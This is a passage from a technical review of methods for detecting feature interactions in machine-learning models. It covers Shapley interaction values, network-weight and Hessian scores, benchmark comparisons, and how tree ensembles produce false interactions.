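SAILS moves each row only within its own interval, so it evaluates the model at fewer unrealistic combinations of values than partial dependence does. But its additive models can represent only pairwise interactions. For example, the slope of x₁x₂x₃ in x₁ is x₂x₃, which no sum of a curve in x₂ and a curve in x₃ can reproduce. Heiß and colleagues therefore advise checking how well the additive models fit, since a poor fit can indicate higher-order interactions. Strong correlations also shift the curves between intervals, which can make a simple interaction look complicated.

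### Shapley interaction values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it. In a model, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between one row's prediction and the average prediction. Shapley interaction values extend this to pairs of features.

Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in the set S keep the values of the row being explained and all other features take values from background data. With p features, the interaction value of x₁ and x₂ is

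The Shapley interaction index measures how much the effect of adding feature 1 to a set of known features changes when feature 2 is also known. It is a weighted average of that change over all subsets S of the other p − 2 features: Φ₁₂ = Σ_S w(S) · [v(S ∪ {1, 2}) − v(S ∪ {1}) − v(S ∪ {2}) + v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (p − |S| − 2)! / (p − 1)! and v(S) is usually the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known.

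The sum runs over all sets S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The expression in brackets is a double difference, in which each of the two features is either known or averaged out. The weights add up to 1 and give every set size the same total weight. Some software splits the value in half and lists one half under (1, 2) and the other under (2, 1).

Oh gives an example with two features, so that S can only be the empty set. Let the features be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the model return 1 if at least one of them is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Take a row in which both are above 0.5. Its prediction is 1, knowing either feature alone also gives 1, and the average prediction is 0.75. The interaction value is

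1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25.

Now let the model return 1 only if both features are above 0.5, and take a row in which x₁ is above 0.5 and x₂ is below. The prediction is 0. Knowing only x₁ gives 0.5, knowing only x₂ gives 0, and the average is 0.25, so the interaction value is

0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25.

The two rows have the same value for opposite reasons. In the first, either feature makes the other unnecessary, while in the second, the low x₂ cancels the effect of x₁. Oh tried to distinguish such cases on fitted models using the sign and size of the values, but the accuracy was zero. Adding the effect of the remaining features made most of them distinguishable.

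Shapley interaction values are closely related to the interaction energy. If the features are independent and the model has no interactions among three or more of them, the double difference is the same for every S. For a term c·x₁x₂, the double difference is c(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the feature means. This is the non-additive part of the pair's joint effect at a given row, so its average square over all rows is the interaction energy. Shapley interaction values are positive for some rows and negative for others, so ranking pairs for the whole model requires averaging their absolute values or squares.

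The two measures differ when three features interact. In the earlier example x₁x₂x₃, the interaction energy of x₁ and x₂ is zero because averaging over x₃ cancels their joint effect. Their Shapley interaction value is x₁x₂x₃/2 because the double difference is x₁x₂x₃ when S contains x₃ and zero when it does not. Shapley interaction values can therefore reveal pairs that partial dependence misses, but they do not show that the effect requires a third feature.

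The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each pair has 2^(p−2) sets S, which is 256 for 10 features and about 268 million for 30. For most models, software has to estimate the sum from a sample of sets.

Tree ensembles allow an exact calculation because the prediction at a leaf depends only on the features on the path to it. The standard algorithm, TreeSHAP, finds v(S) for a tree by sending the row down from the root. If a split uses a feature in S, the row follows the branch its feature value selects. Otherwise, it follows both branches, weighted by the shares of the training rows that went each way. Each leaf then contributes its prediction multiplied by one factor for each feature on its path.

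Features not on the path do not change this contribution. TreeSHAP can therefore keep a running total of the weights for each set size as it moves down the tree, without listing the sets. For a pair, it computes the Shapley value of x₁ once with x₂ known and once with x₂ averaged out, and the interaction value comes from the difference. An ensemble's values are the sums of its trees' values, or their averages in a random forest.

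In Oh's experiments with eight features, computing all pairs for one row in this way took 0.01 seconds for XGBoost and 0.26 seconds for a random forest, compared with 0.2 and 1.8 seconds for a method that used only predictions. The calculation is exact for the fitted ensemble, so the values also include any interactions that the trees learned from noise.

### Scores from a network's weights

A neural network combines features in its hidden units, so its weights contain information about which features can interact. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, use this in a method they call Neural Interaction Detection, or NID. A pair gets a high score if both features have large weights into the same first-layer unit, and if that unit can strongly affect the output:

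score(x₁, x₂) = Σ_s z_s · min(|w_s1|, |w_s2|)

Here w_s1 and w_s2 are the weights from the two features into unit s. The factor z_s is the sum of the products of the absolute weights along each path from s to the output. It is an upper limit on the rate at which the output can change with s. Taking the smaller of the two weights makes the unit's contribution zero if either weight is zero. Tsang and colleagues compared six kinds of average and chose the minimum because it ranked more true interactions ahead of the first false one than the others did.

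Computing the score requires no data or predictions once the network is trained, so it is very fast. However, the score depends on how the analyst trains the network. Tsang and colleagues add a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, because otherwise almost every feature would have some weight into every unit. In one version, they also give each feature its own small network, which can absorb the feature's main effect and keep it out of the shared units.

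Large weights do not prove that there is an interaction. Consider a network with two units that returns

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

This equals x₁ + x₂ for all inputs, so the function is additive. But every weight has absolute value 1, so each unit adds 1 to the score, for a total of 2. NID discards the signs of the weights, so it cannot detect that the interactions in the two units cancel. It also misses interactions that arise only in later layers, and it applies only to feedforward networks.

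### Scores from second derivatives

For a smooth model, the mixed second derivative shows whether the slope in one feature depends on another, but evaluating it only at the data points can miss an interaction. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) illustrates this with a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on, and low when both are on or both are off. The trained network is flat around all four data points, so its second derivatives are zero there, and the interaction lies in the regions between them.

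Their method, Integrated Hessians, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the input x. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which does the same with first derivatives to measure the contribution of a single feature. That contribution is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply the method to it a second time. For two different features, this gives

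Γ₁₂ = (x₁ − x₁′)(x₂ − x₂′) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ dα dβ.

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the derivative is evaluated at x′ + αβ(x − x′). In the on-off example, if the baseline has both features off, the method gives a negative interaction when both are on.

Each feature also has a term for itself, and all the terms add up to f(x) − f(x′). These single-feature terms can contain part of an interaction. For f = x₁x₂ and a baseline of zero, Γ₁₂, Γ₂₁ and the two single-feature terms are each x₁x₂/4. A Shapley interaction value with the same baseline assigns the full product to the pair, so the sizes of the two scores are not comparable.

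Networks with rectified linear units need an extra step because they are piecewise linear, and their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace max(0, x) in the trained network with a smooth approximation called softplus, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)), without retraining it. A larger β follows the original function more closely but requires more points along the line.

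Janizek and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on sums of 20 known interactions among ten features. They removed interactions from the data in order of their scores and retrained the network, so a good ranking should make the error rise quickly. For interactions of the form tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ), the error rose faster with the method than with NID or with second derivatives at the data points. The method beat every alternative except a sampled Shapley index, which required far more computation. They estimated that the index would take 1,000 hours for 500 features and 1,000 rows.

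Integrated Hessians does not work for tree ensembles, which have no useful derivatives. Its results also depend on the baseline. When no single baseline is natural, Janizek and colleagues use several training rows as baselines and average the results.

### Comparing a full model with a restricted one

Each score so far describes one fitted model, but Sorokina and colleagues train two and compare their errors. The full model can use any combination of features, while the restricted model cannot contain an interaction between x₁ and x₂. The score is the restricted model's test error minus the full model's test error, divided by the standard deviation of the response. The restriction should make predictions worse if the two features interact in the target function, and should make no difference otherwise.

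The second condition rules out many learning algorithms. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both matter but do not interact, and the learner is a single decision tree. To exclude an interaction, the analyst has to prevent the tree from using both features on one branch. If the tree splits on x₁ at the root, it can never use x₂, so it loses the whole main effect of x₂. The error rises, so the test reports an interaction that does not exist.

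Bagging, which averages trees grown on random resamples of the data, does not solve this. Each tree is fitted to the whole target function, so most start with the stronger feature and leave the other out. Even if half the trees used x₁ and half used x₂, the average would contain only half of each effect.

An additive ensemble avoids the problem because it sums its trees' predictions. One tree can fit the effect of x₁, and the next can fit the remaining errors, which still contain the effect of x₂. The sum includes both effects in full, although no tree uses both features. Sorokina and colleagues suggest that gradient boosting might work for this reason, but they use their own ensemble, Additive Groves.

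A grove is a sum of several trees. The algorithm retrains each tree in turn on whatever the others leave unexplained, until the predictions stabilize. It begins with very small trees and enlarges them gradually, which helps different trees capture different additive parts. The final model averages 100 groves grown on different resamples. To build the restricted version, the algorithm trains two candidates for every tree, one without x₁ and one without x₂, and keeps the one that predicts better on rows left out of the resample.

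The score is rarely zero, so Sorokina and colleagues train the full model ten times with different random seeds and report an interaction only if the score exceeds three standard deviations of the full model's error. They tested 28 pairs with 1,000 training rows and a known function. Five strong interactions scored far above the threshold, a sixth barely passed, and no pair without an interaction passed. The method missed two weak interactions involving features that varied over only a narrow range.

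They also applied it to sightings of house finches in the north-eastern United States and found an interaction between year and location. An eye disease had been spreading slowly through the region, so the geographical pattern of the birds' abundance changed over the decade.

The method tests whether an interaction improves predictions on real rows, so it does not rely on predictions for artificial combinations of values. But the analyst has to train a new model for every pair. The method can also miss an interaction completely if another feature is a close substitute for x₁ or x₂, because the restricted model can use the substitute.

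### FAST and additive models with pair terms

Some models contain explicit pair terms. A GA²M adds two-feature terms to a sum of single-feature curves, but only a limited number, so that the model stays readable. With 100 features there are 4,950 possible pairs, so fitting the model requires a quick way to choose among them. Lou, Caruana, Gehrke and Hooker introduced FAST for this purpose in 2013.

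FAST begins with an additive model of main effects and takes its residuals, the differences between the observed responses and the predictions. For each pair of features x₁ and x₂, it cuts the range of each feature once. The two cuts divide the plane into four quadrants, and FAST uses the average residual in each quadrant as its prediction there. It tries all combinations of cuts, and the pair's score is the largest reduction in squared error. The pairs with the highest scores become candidates for full pair terms.

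The search is fast because FAST first groups the values of each feature into bins and stores running totals of the residuals. It can then look up the sum for any quadrant without rereading the data rows.

Four constant values describe an interaction only crudely. A fine checkerboard pattern mostly averages out within each quadrant and gets a low score. Errors in the main effects can also give high scores to pairs that don't interact. If the additive model has not captured all the curvature in x₁, cutting on x₁ reduces the error regardless of x₂, which can raise the score of every pair that includes x₁. In Gao and Sun's experiments, 83% of the false pairs chosen with FAST contained one feature with a main effect, and the pair term helped to fit the remaining curvature.

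### Why pair terms need purification

It might seem that an analyst could simply read the interactions from the pair terms of such a model. But the same predictions can come from different combinations of main effects and pair terms. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show this for two features that are each 0 or 1. Here are three descriptions of a function that equals 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise:

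| Constant | Main effect of each feature | Pair term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +1 if both are 1 |
| 0 | +1 if the feature is 1 | −1 if at least one is 1 |
| 0.25 | +0.25 if it is 1, −0.25 if it is 0 | +0.25 if they are equal, −0.25 if they differ |

The first description has no main effects and a positive "and" term, while the second has strong main effects and a negative "or" term. A reader would draw contradictory conclusions from them, although they give identical predictions.

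Lengerich and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by counting as interaction only what main effects cannot explain. This is the rule of the functional ANOVA, the centred decomposition from the first section. It requires every row and column of a pair term to average zero, so that no part of the term could be attributed to a single feature. If all four combinations are equally common, only the third description in the table satisfies this rule.

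Their algorithm, which they call purification, works on any model with constant predictions within bins, including tree ensembles:

1. Subtract the average of each row from the pair term and add it to the main effect of the row feature.
2. Do the same for the columns and the column feature.
3. Repeat until all the averages are zero.
4. Move the average of each main effect into the constant.

If the model has three-feature terms, the algorithm starts with those and moves their averages into the pair terms. The model's predictions stay the same throughout. When all cells have equal weight, one pass through the rows and columns is enough, and the result for the six-cell table is the non-additive part from the previous section. With other weights, each pass at least halves the amount left to move.

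The purified terms depend on how much weight each combination of feature values gets. Lengerich and colleagues compare equal weights, weights that follow the training data, and a mixture of the two. In models that imitate COMPAS, a system for predicting reoffending, the choice of weights considerably changed the strength of the main effects. Gao and Sun's interaction energy uses weights that treat the two features as independent, so it can differ from the size of a term purified with the observed weights.

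Purification can have a large effect. In a boosted model of Californian house prices with at most two splits along any tree branch, the term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This disappeared once purification moved the main effects out of the term. A GA²M needs less correction because it fits main effects first, but some still end up in its pair terms. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification noticeably changed the main effect of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

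### The benchmark functions F1 to F10

To compare scores, researchers need data with known interactions. Many use ten functions that Tsang and colleagues collected in 2017, known as F1 to F10. The first comes from earlier work, and Sorokina and colleagues used it for the test with 28 pairs. Each function depends on up to ten features and combines products, powers, logarithms, trigonometric functions and other forms. F10, for example, is

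sinh(x₁ + x₂) + arccos(tanh(x₃ + x₅ + x₇)) + cos(x₄ + x₅) + sec(x₇x₉).

A pair counts as true if both features occur in the same non-additive term, so every pair in a term with more than two features counts. F10 therefore has six true pairs: x₁ with x₂, the three pairs among x₃, x₅ and x₇, x₄ with x₅, and x₇ with x₉. The other functions have between 8 and 15 each, and the total for all ten is 104.

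These labels don't show how strong each interaction is. Gao and Sun calculated the size of every true interaction from the functions themselves and found that 40 of the 104 were below 2% of the function's standard deviation. Of these, 38 came from splitting larger terms into pairs. The other two pairs do not interact at all in Gao and Sun's data, where the features lie between 0 and 1, so no score should be expected to find them. One is x₆ and x₇ in F5, which share the term |x₆ + x₇|. The absolute value matters in Tsang and colleagues' data, where the features range from −1 to 1, but when neither feature can be negative, the term is just x₆ + x₇. The other is x₃ and x₆ in F7, whose term max(x₃x₄ + x₆, 0) reduces to x₃x₄ + x₆.

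Tsang and colleagues compared scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. NID averaged 0.92 over the ten functions, Additive Groves 0.87, and the H-statistic on RuleFit models 0.76. The separate networks for main effects raised NID's AUC on F4 from 0.85 to 0.996. On F6 they lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70, because they fitted an interaction among three features as three separate curves.

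### The 2026 ranking comparison

In November 2026, Gao and Sun published a broader comparison on twelve functions: F1 to F10, Friedman's test problem and one smooth function. They generated 10,000 rows from each and repeated the experiment with 32 random seeds. Their main measure is Recall@15, the share of true pairs that rank in the top 15. Average precision also accounts for the rest of the ranking, and both measures equal 1 if every true pair ranks above every false one.

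| Model | Score | Recall@15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Interaction energy | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost | TreeSHAP | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| XGBoost | H-statistic | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | Interaction energy | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | Integrated Hessians | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | NID | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The scores within each group used the same fitted models, so differences between them come from the scores alone. H did badly because of its denominator. The interaction energy and TreeSHAP differed by only 0.01, which is too little to favor either. This is as expected, since the two scores coincide when features are independent and interact only in pairs. TreeSHAP is convenient for trees, while the energy works for any model that returns predictions. Integrated Hessians was also close to the energy on the networks.

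NID did much worse than its AUC of 0.92 would suggest, which may be partly because there were more false pairs. An AUC of 0.92 means that an average true pair ranks below 8% of the false ones. With the 45 pairs per function that Tsang and colleagues had, about three false pairs would rank above it. With 425 false pairs, as in Gao and Sun's run of F4 with 30 features, 34 would, more than enough to fill the top 15. The networks also differed, and NID depends on how the analyst trains them.

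Gao and Sun also ran six existing software packages. TreeSHAP-IQ, another exact method for trees, had a Recall@15 of 0.87. Archipelago, which averages double differences between an input and a baseline, reached 0.77. Two Shapley methods that work with any model, SHAP-IQ and Faith-Shap, reached 0.72 and 0.56, and *hstats* reached 0.46. Iterative random forests came last, with 0.44 and an average precision of only 0.22. This method selects features that often occur together on tree branches, but features can occur together without interacting.

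The ranking comparison did not include SAILS, Greenwell and colleagues' score, Additive Groves or FAST.

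## How fitting trees creates interactions that the data do not have

Iterative random forests did poorly in the ranking comparison, but the idea behind them, that features on the same branch interact, is common. According to *Feature Interaction Constraints*, a page of XGBoost's documentation, variables that appear together on one path interact. *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests* (2021) describes geneticists who rank pairs of gene variants by how often the two occur together on the paths of a forest. But tree algorithms put features on the same path even when the target function is additive and all the features are independent, and the resulting predictions then usually contain interactions. Correlation adds further false interactions, which the next section covers.

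### When a tree is exactly additive

Boulesteix and colleagues consider a tree for two yes-or-no features that have only main effects. Ideally, the tree splits on x₁ at the root and then on x₂ in both branches, and x₂ changes the prediction by the same amount in each. The double difference is then zero. Any of these departures creates an interaction in the tree:

- One branch splits on x₂, and the other uses a different feature instead.
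- One branch splits on x₂, and the other stops.
- Both branches split on x₂, but its effect differs between them.

If x₂ has many values, both branches also need to cut it at the same points.

Random variation in a finite sample almost always produces one of these departures. Suppose each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ has 25 rows, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A tree with four leaves estimates the effect of x₂ separately in each branch, from 50 rows. Each leaf average has a standard error of 0.2, so the double difference of the four averages has a standard error of 0.4. The tree would typically contain an interaction of about that size, although the target function has none.

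More data would not solve the problem in a random forest, because each split can use only a random subset of the features. For classification, this subset's size is usually the square root of the number of features. With 100 features, x₂ then has a 10% chance of being available at any given split. It is available in both branches below the root in only 1% of cases, and in exactly one of them in 18%. Boulesteix and colleagues point out that some trees would therefore miss the ideal pattern even with an infinite sample.

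They conclude that a tree almost always looks as if it contains interactions. In 2014, they knew of no standard way to tell from a forest's trees alone whether those interactions were real.

### An example with four cells

A small noiseless example shows how different ensembles affect a false interaction. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the target be x₁ + x₂. A tree with four leaves could reproduce this exactly, but each tree here may have only three. The first tree splits on x₁, and then on x₂ only where x₁ = 1. A second tree fits the residuals, and the model adds its full prediction to that of the first.

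| Cell | Target | First tree | Residual | Second tree | Sum of both trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

In the first tree, x₂ has no effect when x₁ = 0 and an effect of 1 when x₁ = 1, so the double difference is 1. The non-additive part has magnitude 1/4 in every cell, with alternating signs, so the interaction energy is 1/16. The total variance of the predictions is 3/8, so H² is 1/6.

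The residuals contain the effect of x₂ where x₁ = 0, which the first tree missed. The second tree splits on x₂ first, because a split on x₁ would not reduce the error. Its remaining split would give the same gain in either branch, and in the table it splits the branch with x₂ = 0. The sum of the two trees has a double difference of 0.5 and an H² of 1/42, or about 0.024. Splitting the other branch would give the same double difference but an H² of about 0.038.

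Each further tree halves the double difference, so it is about 0.002 after ten trees. Boosting can remove a false interaction because the interaction is an error, and each new tree fits the remaining errors.

Boosted models usually multiply each tree by a small learning rate, and in this example a smaller rate reduces the false interaction. With a starting prediction of 1, the average, and a rate of 0.1, the effects of x₁ and x₂ have each grown to about 0.15 after two trees, but the double difference is only 0.005. Most of the target function is still in the residuals when the second tree is grown, so its error is nearly equal and opposite to that of the first.

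On real data, the cancellation stays incomplete. A double difference of 0.1 in four equally common cells adds only 0.0006 to the mean squared error. If the noise has a variance of 1, this is far too little to notice, and training usually stops once the error on held-out rows no longer improves.

### What averaging removes

A random forest has no such correction, since it grows each tree independently. Averaging can remove a false interaction only if the trees make different mistakes. There are four ways to build a three-leaf tree for x₁ + x₂, because the root can split on either feature and the second split can be in either branch. Two of these trees have a double difference of 1 and the other two have −1. If all four are equally common in the forest, the average prediction is 0.25, 1, 1 and 1.75 in the four cells. This function is additive, but the effect of each feature has shrunk from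 1 to 0.75.

But the trees do not always differ in this way. Let the target function be 2x₁ + x₂, and let x₁ equal 1 in 70% of the rows. If both features are available at every split, each three-leaf tree splits on x₁ first because its effect is stronger. It then splits on x₂ where x₁ = 1, because that branch has more rows and splitting it reduces the total error more. Every tree has a double difference of 1, and so does their average, however many trees there are. The trees in a real forest are much deeper, but a minimum number of rows per leaf can have a similar effect, since the smaller branch becomes too small to split first.

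In Oh's experiments, the largest false interactions were somewhat stronger in random forests than in XGBoost, which is consistent with this. The additive target was x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄, and the noise was only about 7% as large as the variation in this function. Much of the false interaction therefore probably came from approximating straight lines with steps.

Oh also found that these steps make single comparisons unreliable. Oh compared the explained row with other rows to label how each feature acts in a prediction, for example alone or only in combination with others. When each comparison had one vote, the labels on fitted models agreed with those on the target function in only 42–52% of cases. Averaging the effects over many comparisons and ignoring very small ones raised agreement to 95%.

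### Ensembles pay no penalty for needless interactions

Tree ensembles penalize a split that brings a second feature into a branch no more than a split that reuses the first. Du and Linero (2018) argue in *Interaction Detection with Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles* that this lack of an extra penalty is the basic reason for false interactions. They study Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a model that adds up the predictions of many small trees. BART starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible ensembles, and then samples ensembles that are plausible given both the prior and the data.

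The BART prior picks each split's feature at random, using the same probabilities in every tree. Suppose only x₁ and x₂ are relevant, both are equally likely to be picked, and 20 of the trees have a second split below the first. The chance that none of these trees combines the two features is one in 2²⁰, about one in a million. Under the prior, an interaction between any two relevant features is therefore almost certain. The data are evidence against such an interaction only if it makes the predictions noticeably worse, which a weak interaction does not.

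Good predictions offer no protection either. Du and Linero explain that a model which predicts as accurately as theory allows will typically include all the true interactions, but may include false ones too. In one of their examples, 100 rows with 100 features come from

x₁ + x₂² + x₃ + x₄² + x₅ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄.

A version of BART with smoothed trees found all three interactions but added a false one between x₂ and x₄. Both features are relevant and interact with x₃, so the prior strongly favours an interaction between them. Iterative random forests reported two false interactions and missed the one between x₃ and x₄.

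To avoid false interactions, Du and Linero change the prior. Their model, the Dirichlet process forest, sorts the trees into groups and gives each group its own probabilities for selecting features. The prior concentrates these probabilities on very few features, so one group might split only on x₁ and another only on x₂ and x₃. Two features can interact only if some group uses both, which the prior makes unlikely unless the data support it. If every group uses a single feature, the model is additive.

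They compared the methods on four kinds of simulated data, with 100 repetitions each. The smoothed version of BART reported between 1.5 and 2 false interactions on average, both for the function above and for the same function without its three interactions. The new model had the best balance of false and missed interactions in all four settings. The two models had very similar prediction errors, so comparing them on test data would not have revealed the false interactions.

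The new prior roughly doubles the computing time, from 118 seconds for the smoothed version of BART to 241 seconds on data with 250 rows and 250 features. It also relies on a first BART fit to discard irrelevant features, and it cannot correct an existing forest or XGBoost model. Du and Linero believe that the missing penalty also affects other tree ensembles, but their theoretical argument covers only BART.

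On the Boston housing data, their model kept a single interaction, between the share of lower-status residents and the distance to employment centres, and selected it in every round of cross-validation. Friedman and Popescu had used the H-statistic to find this interaction and several others. The true interactions are unknown, so the shorter list is not necessarily better.

### Why a single tree learns additive functions slowly

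An additive model estimates the effect of x₂ from all the rows, while a tree estimates it separately in each branch, using only the rows there. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) show how much accuracy this loses in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*. Their result covers any tree that splits on one feature at a time and predicts the average response in each leaf. To prove it, they assume that one sample determines the splits and a separate sample provides the averages.

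The prediction error of such a tree has two parts. One is the variation of the target function within the leaves, which a constant prediction cannot follow. The other comes from noise in the leaf averages, and is roughly proportional to the number of leaves divided by the number of rows. Suppose the target function is a sum of s smooth curves, one for each of s features, and each leaf has width δ in all of these features. Covering the range of the data then takes about 1/δˢ leaves. With n rows and noise variance σ², the error is, up to constant factors,

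δ² + σ² / (n δˢ).

Narrower leaves reduce the first term but increase the second. The best width is proportional to n^(−1/(s+2)), and the error then falls as

n^(−2/(s+2)).

This is the same rate that applies to an arbitrary smooth function of s features, with every possible interaction, so additivity does not improve the tree's rate. A method designed for additive functions can reach an error proportional to s/n^(2/3), unless the number of irrelevant features is extremely large. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many rows with such a method, but with a tree it takes 64 times as many for 10 relevant features and 2,048 times as many for 20.

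Tan and colleagues attribute the slow rate to averaging within leaves, which ignores the information in all the other leaves. They do not attribute it to greedy splitting, in which the algorithm chooses each split for its immediate gain, because the bound also holds if someone who knows the target function chooses all the splits.

The theorem concerns only prediction error, but averaging within leaves also creates false interactions. When a tree estimates the same effect many times from small groups of rows, the estimates differ by chance. A feature whose effect differs between branches is, by definition, interacting with the features that separate the branches.

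In simulations by Tan and colleagues with 50 features, of which 10 or 20 were relevant, the error of single trees fell at almost exactly the predicted rates. The error of random forests fell markedly faster, though still more slowly than the best possible rate for additive functions. These results suggest that resampling the rows and features helps but does not solve the problem. Chi (2024), in *Analyze Additive and Interaction Effects via Collaborative Trees*, makes the stronger claim that resampling does not improve a tree's limited ability to fit sums of features.

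### Which pairs become false interactions

Gao and Sun tested boosted trees on additive data. Their target function was sin x₆ + 0.5x₇² + 0.5x₈, with 20,000 rows, independent features and little noise. One method they used was DIAMOND, which compares each pair of features with pairs of artificial features that carry no signal. With XGBoost and 50 features, DIAMOND reported at least one interaction in 90% of runs. In 96% of its false pairs, both features had main effects.

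Gao and Sun explain that the boosted model had attributed a little of the two curved main effects, sin x₆ and 0.5x₇², to an interaction between x₆ and x₇. A deep tree may cut x₆ at one point where x₇ is small and at a slightly different point where x₇ is large. Both cuts approximate the sine curve reasonably well, but together they make the fitted curve in x₆ depend on x₇. The artificial features have no curves to approximate, so they produce no such interaction, and the false pair looks real when compared with them. Screening out irrelevant features would remove most of the noise pairs that the H-statistic ranks highly, but few of these false pairs.

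Gao and Sun trained XGBoost on two separate sets of rows, so they could also see which false interactions recur. On additive data, a single model typically contained about three pairs whose interaction exceeded 2% of the spread of its predictions. Even when they kept only pairs that passed this threshold in both models, some false pairs remained in every run. Most of these disappeared when they also required the interaction to have the same pattern in both models. So an algorithm can repeatedly create a false interaction between the same two features, but with a different pattern each time.

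The patterns that did recur were mostly tiny. One version of the test set no minimum size for an interaction. Among the false pairs it kept on additive data, the median interaction shared by the two models was 0.08% of the spread of the predictions, compared with 24% for true pairs in comparable data. Neural networks also had recurring false interactions, with a median of 0.16%, so approximation error is not unique to trees.

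### Shallow trees and interaction constraints

The simplest way to prevent false interactions is to boost trees with only one split, called stumps, because their sum is always additive. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) gives an example with about 82,000 synthetic claims for workplace injuries, in which a model of 484 stumps predicts the final cost of a claim from ten features. The model is additive in the logarithm of the cost. Being female adds about 0.32 to this logarithm, which corresponds to a 38% higher expected cost, whatever the values of the other features.

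Stumps cannot represent real interactions either. In Friedman and Popescu's artificial example, limiting the model to main effects more than doubled its error. Trees of depth two, which split at most twice along a branch, can represent interactions between two features but not among three. They can still create false interactions between pairs, as in the four-cell example, where the first tree has depth two.

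Interaction constraints are more selective. The user gives XGBoost a list of feature groups, such as {0, 1} and {2, 3, 4}. Once a branch has split on feature 0, it can split only on features 0 and 1. In Mayer's second model, eight of the ten features could interact freely, while the year of the accident and the worker's sex were each in a separate group, so the model had to be additive in these two features.

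Mayer also shows how to check the result with Shapley values. If the model is additive in a feature, all rows with the same value of that feature get the same Shapley value for it, so plotting the Shapley values against the feature values gives a clean curve. If the feature interacts with others, the points scatter vertically. In the second model, only the two constrained features had clean curves.

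When groups overlap, two features can end up on the same branch even if no group contains both. Suppose the groups are {0, 1} and {1, 3, 4}, and the root splits on feature 0. The next split can use only features 0 and 1. But if it uses feature 1, which belongs to both groups, the following split can use any feature in either group, so features 0 and 3 can share a branch. To guarantee that two features never share a branch, the user has to avoid such links between their groups.

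The larger difficulty is that the user needs to know in advance which features interact. A constraint that excludes a real interaction makes the predictions worse, and false interactions can still arise within an allowed group. Constraints are therefore most useful when the user has outside knowledge or when regulations forbid certain combinations of features. Friedman and Popescu proposed a milder restriction, mainly to address correlated features. It gives a bonus for splitting again on a feature that the branch already uses.

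### Fitting main effects first

Another approach is to select the pairs from the data, but only after fitting the main effects as fully as possible. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used GA²M, first boosts small trees that each use one feature, then selects pairs with FAST, and finally boosts small trees for those pairs. In the four-cell example, the first stage would fit x₁ + x₂ completely, leaving nothing for the pair's trees to fit.

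If the first stage is inaccurate, however, the pair terms fit what it has missed. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, try to prevent this with a method called GAMI-Tree:

1. Boost trees that each split on a single feature and fit a straight line in every leaf instead of a constant. At each step, add only the tree that reduces the error most. Stop when the error on held-out rows no longer improves.
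2. For every pair of features, fit a small tree to the residuals that splits on one feature and fits a curve in the other. Repeat with the roles swapped, and keep the better of the two trees.
3. Select the ten pairs with the smallest error, and boost trees for those pairs.
4. Return to the first step, for up to five rounds, until neither stage improves the model.
5. Purify the pair terms, so that no part of a main effect remains in them as a false interaction.

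Straight lines follow a smooth curve more closely than steps do, so less of each main effect is left for the pair terms to fit. The search in the second step also detects patterns that FAST misses. In one simulation with independent features and 50,000 rows, a neural network model that selects its pairs with FAST missed two interactions made of sine waves, while GAMI-Tree found both.

The search is slower than FAST, but still practical. With 50 features and 10 million rows, examining all pairs took about a minute and fitting a model took four to five minutes. The model's main limitation is that it has no terms for interactions among three or more features. On a target function with two three-way interactions and independent features, GAMI-Tree's test error was 0.56 and XGBoost's was 0.32, with noise alone accounting for 0.25 of each. GAMI-Tree predicted better than XGBoost on the three functions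 without such interactions.

Fitting main effects first does not by itself limit the number of false pairs. When Gao and Sun used the error on held-out rows to choose the number of pair terms in an explainable boosting machine, it kept 20, the maximum, in every run on data with three true interactions. Pair terms that fit leftover curvature in the main effects also lower this error.

### Growing several trees at once

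Boosting finishes each tree before it starts the next, so a tree may split on x₂ below x₁ when x₂ would be better placed in a tree of its own. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction with FIGS, an algorithm that grows several trees at the same time and adds their predictions. At every step, FIGS considers splitting each leaf of each existing tree or starting a new tree, and takes the option that most reduces the current residuals.

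Suppose the four-cell example has one row per cell and FIGS first splits on x₁. The remaining squared error is 1. Splitting one of the two leaves on x₂ would remove only half of this error, because each leaf contains two of the four rows. Starting a new tree with a split on x₂ would remove all of it, because that split applies to all four rows. FIGS therefore starts a new tree and reproduces x₁ + x₂ exactly, with two splits and no interaction.

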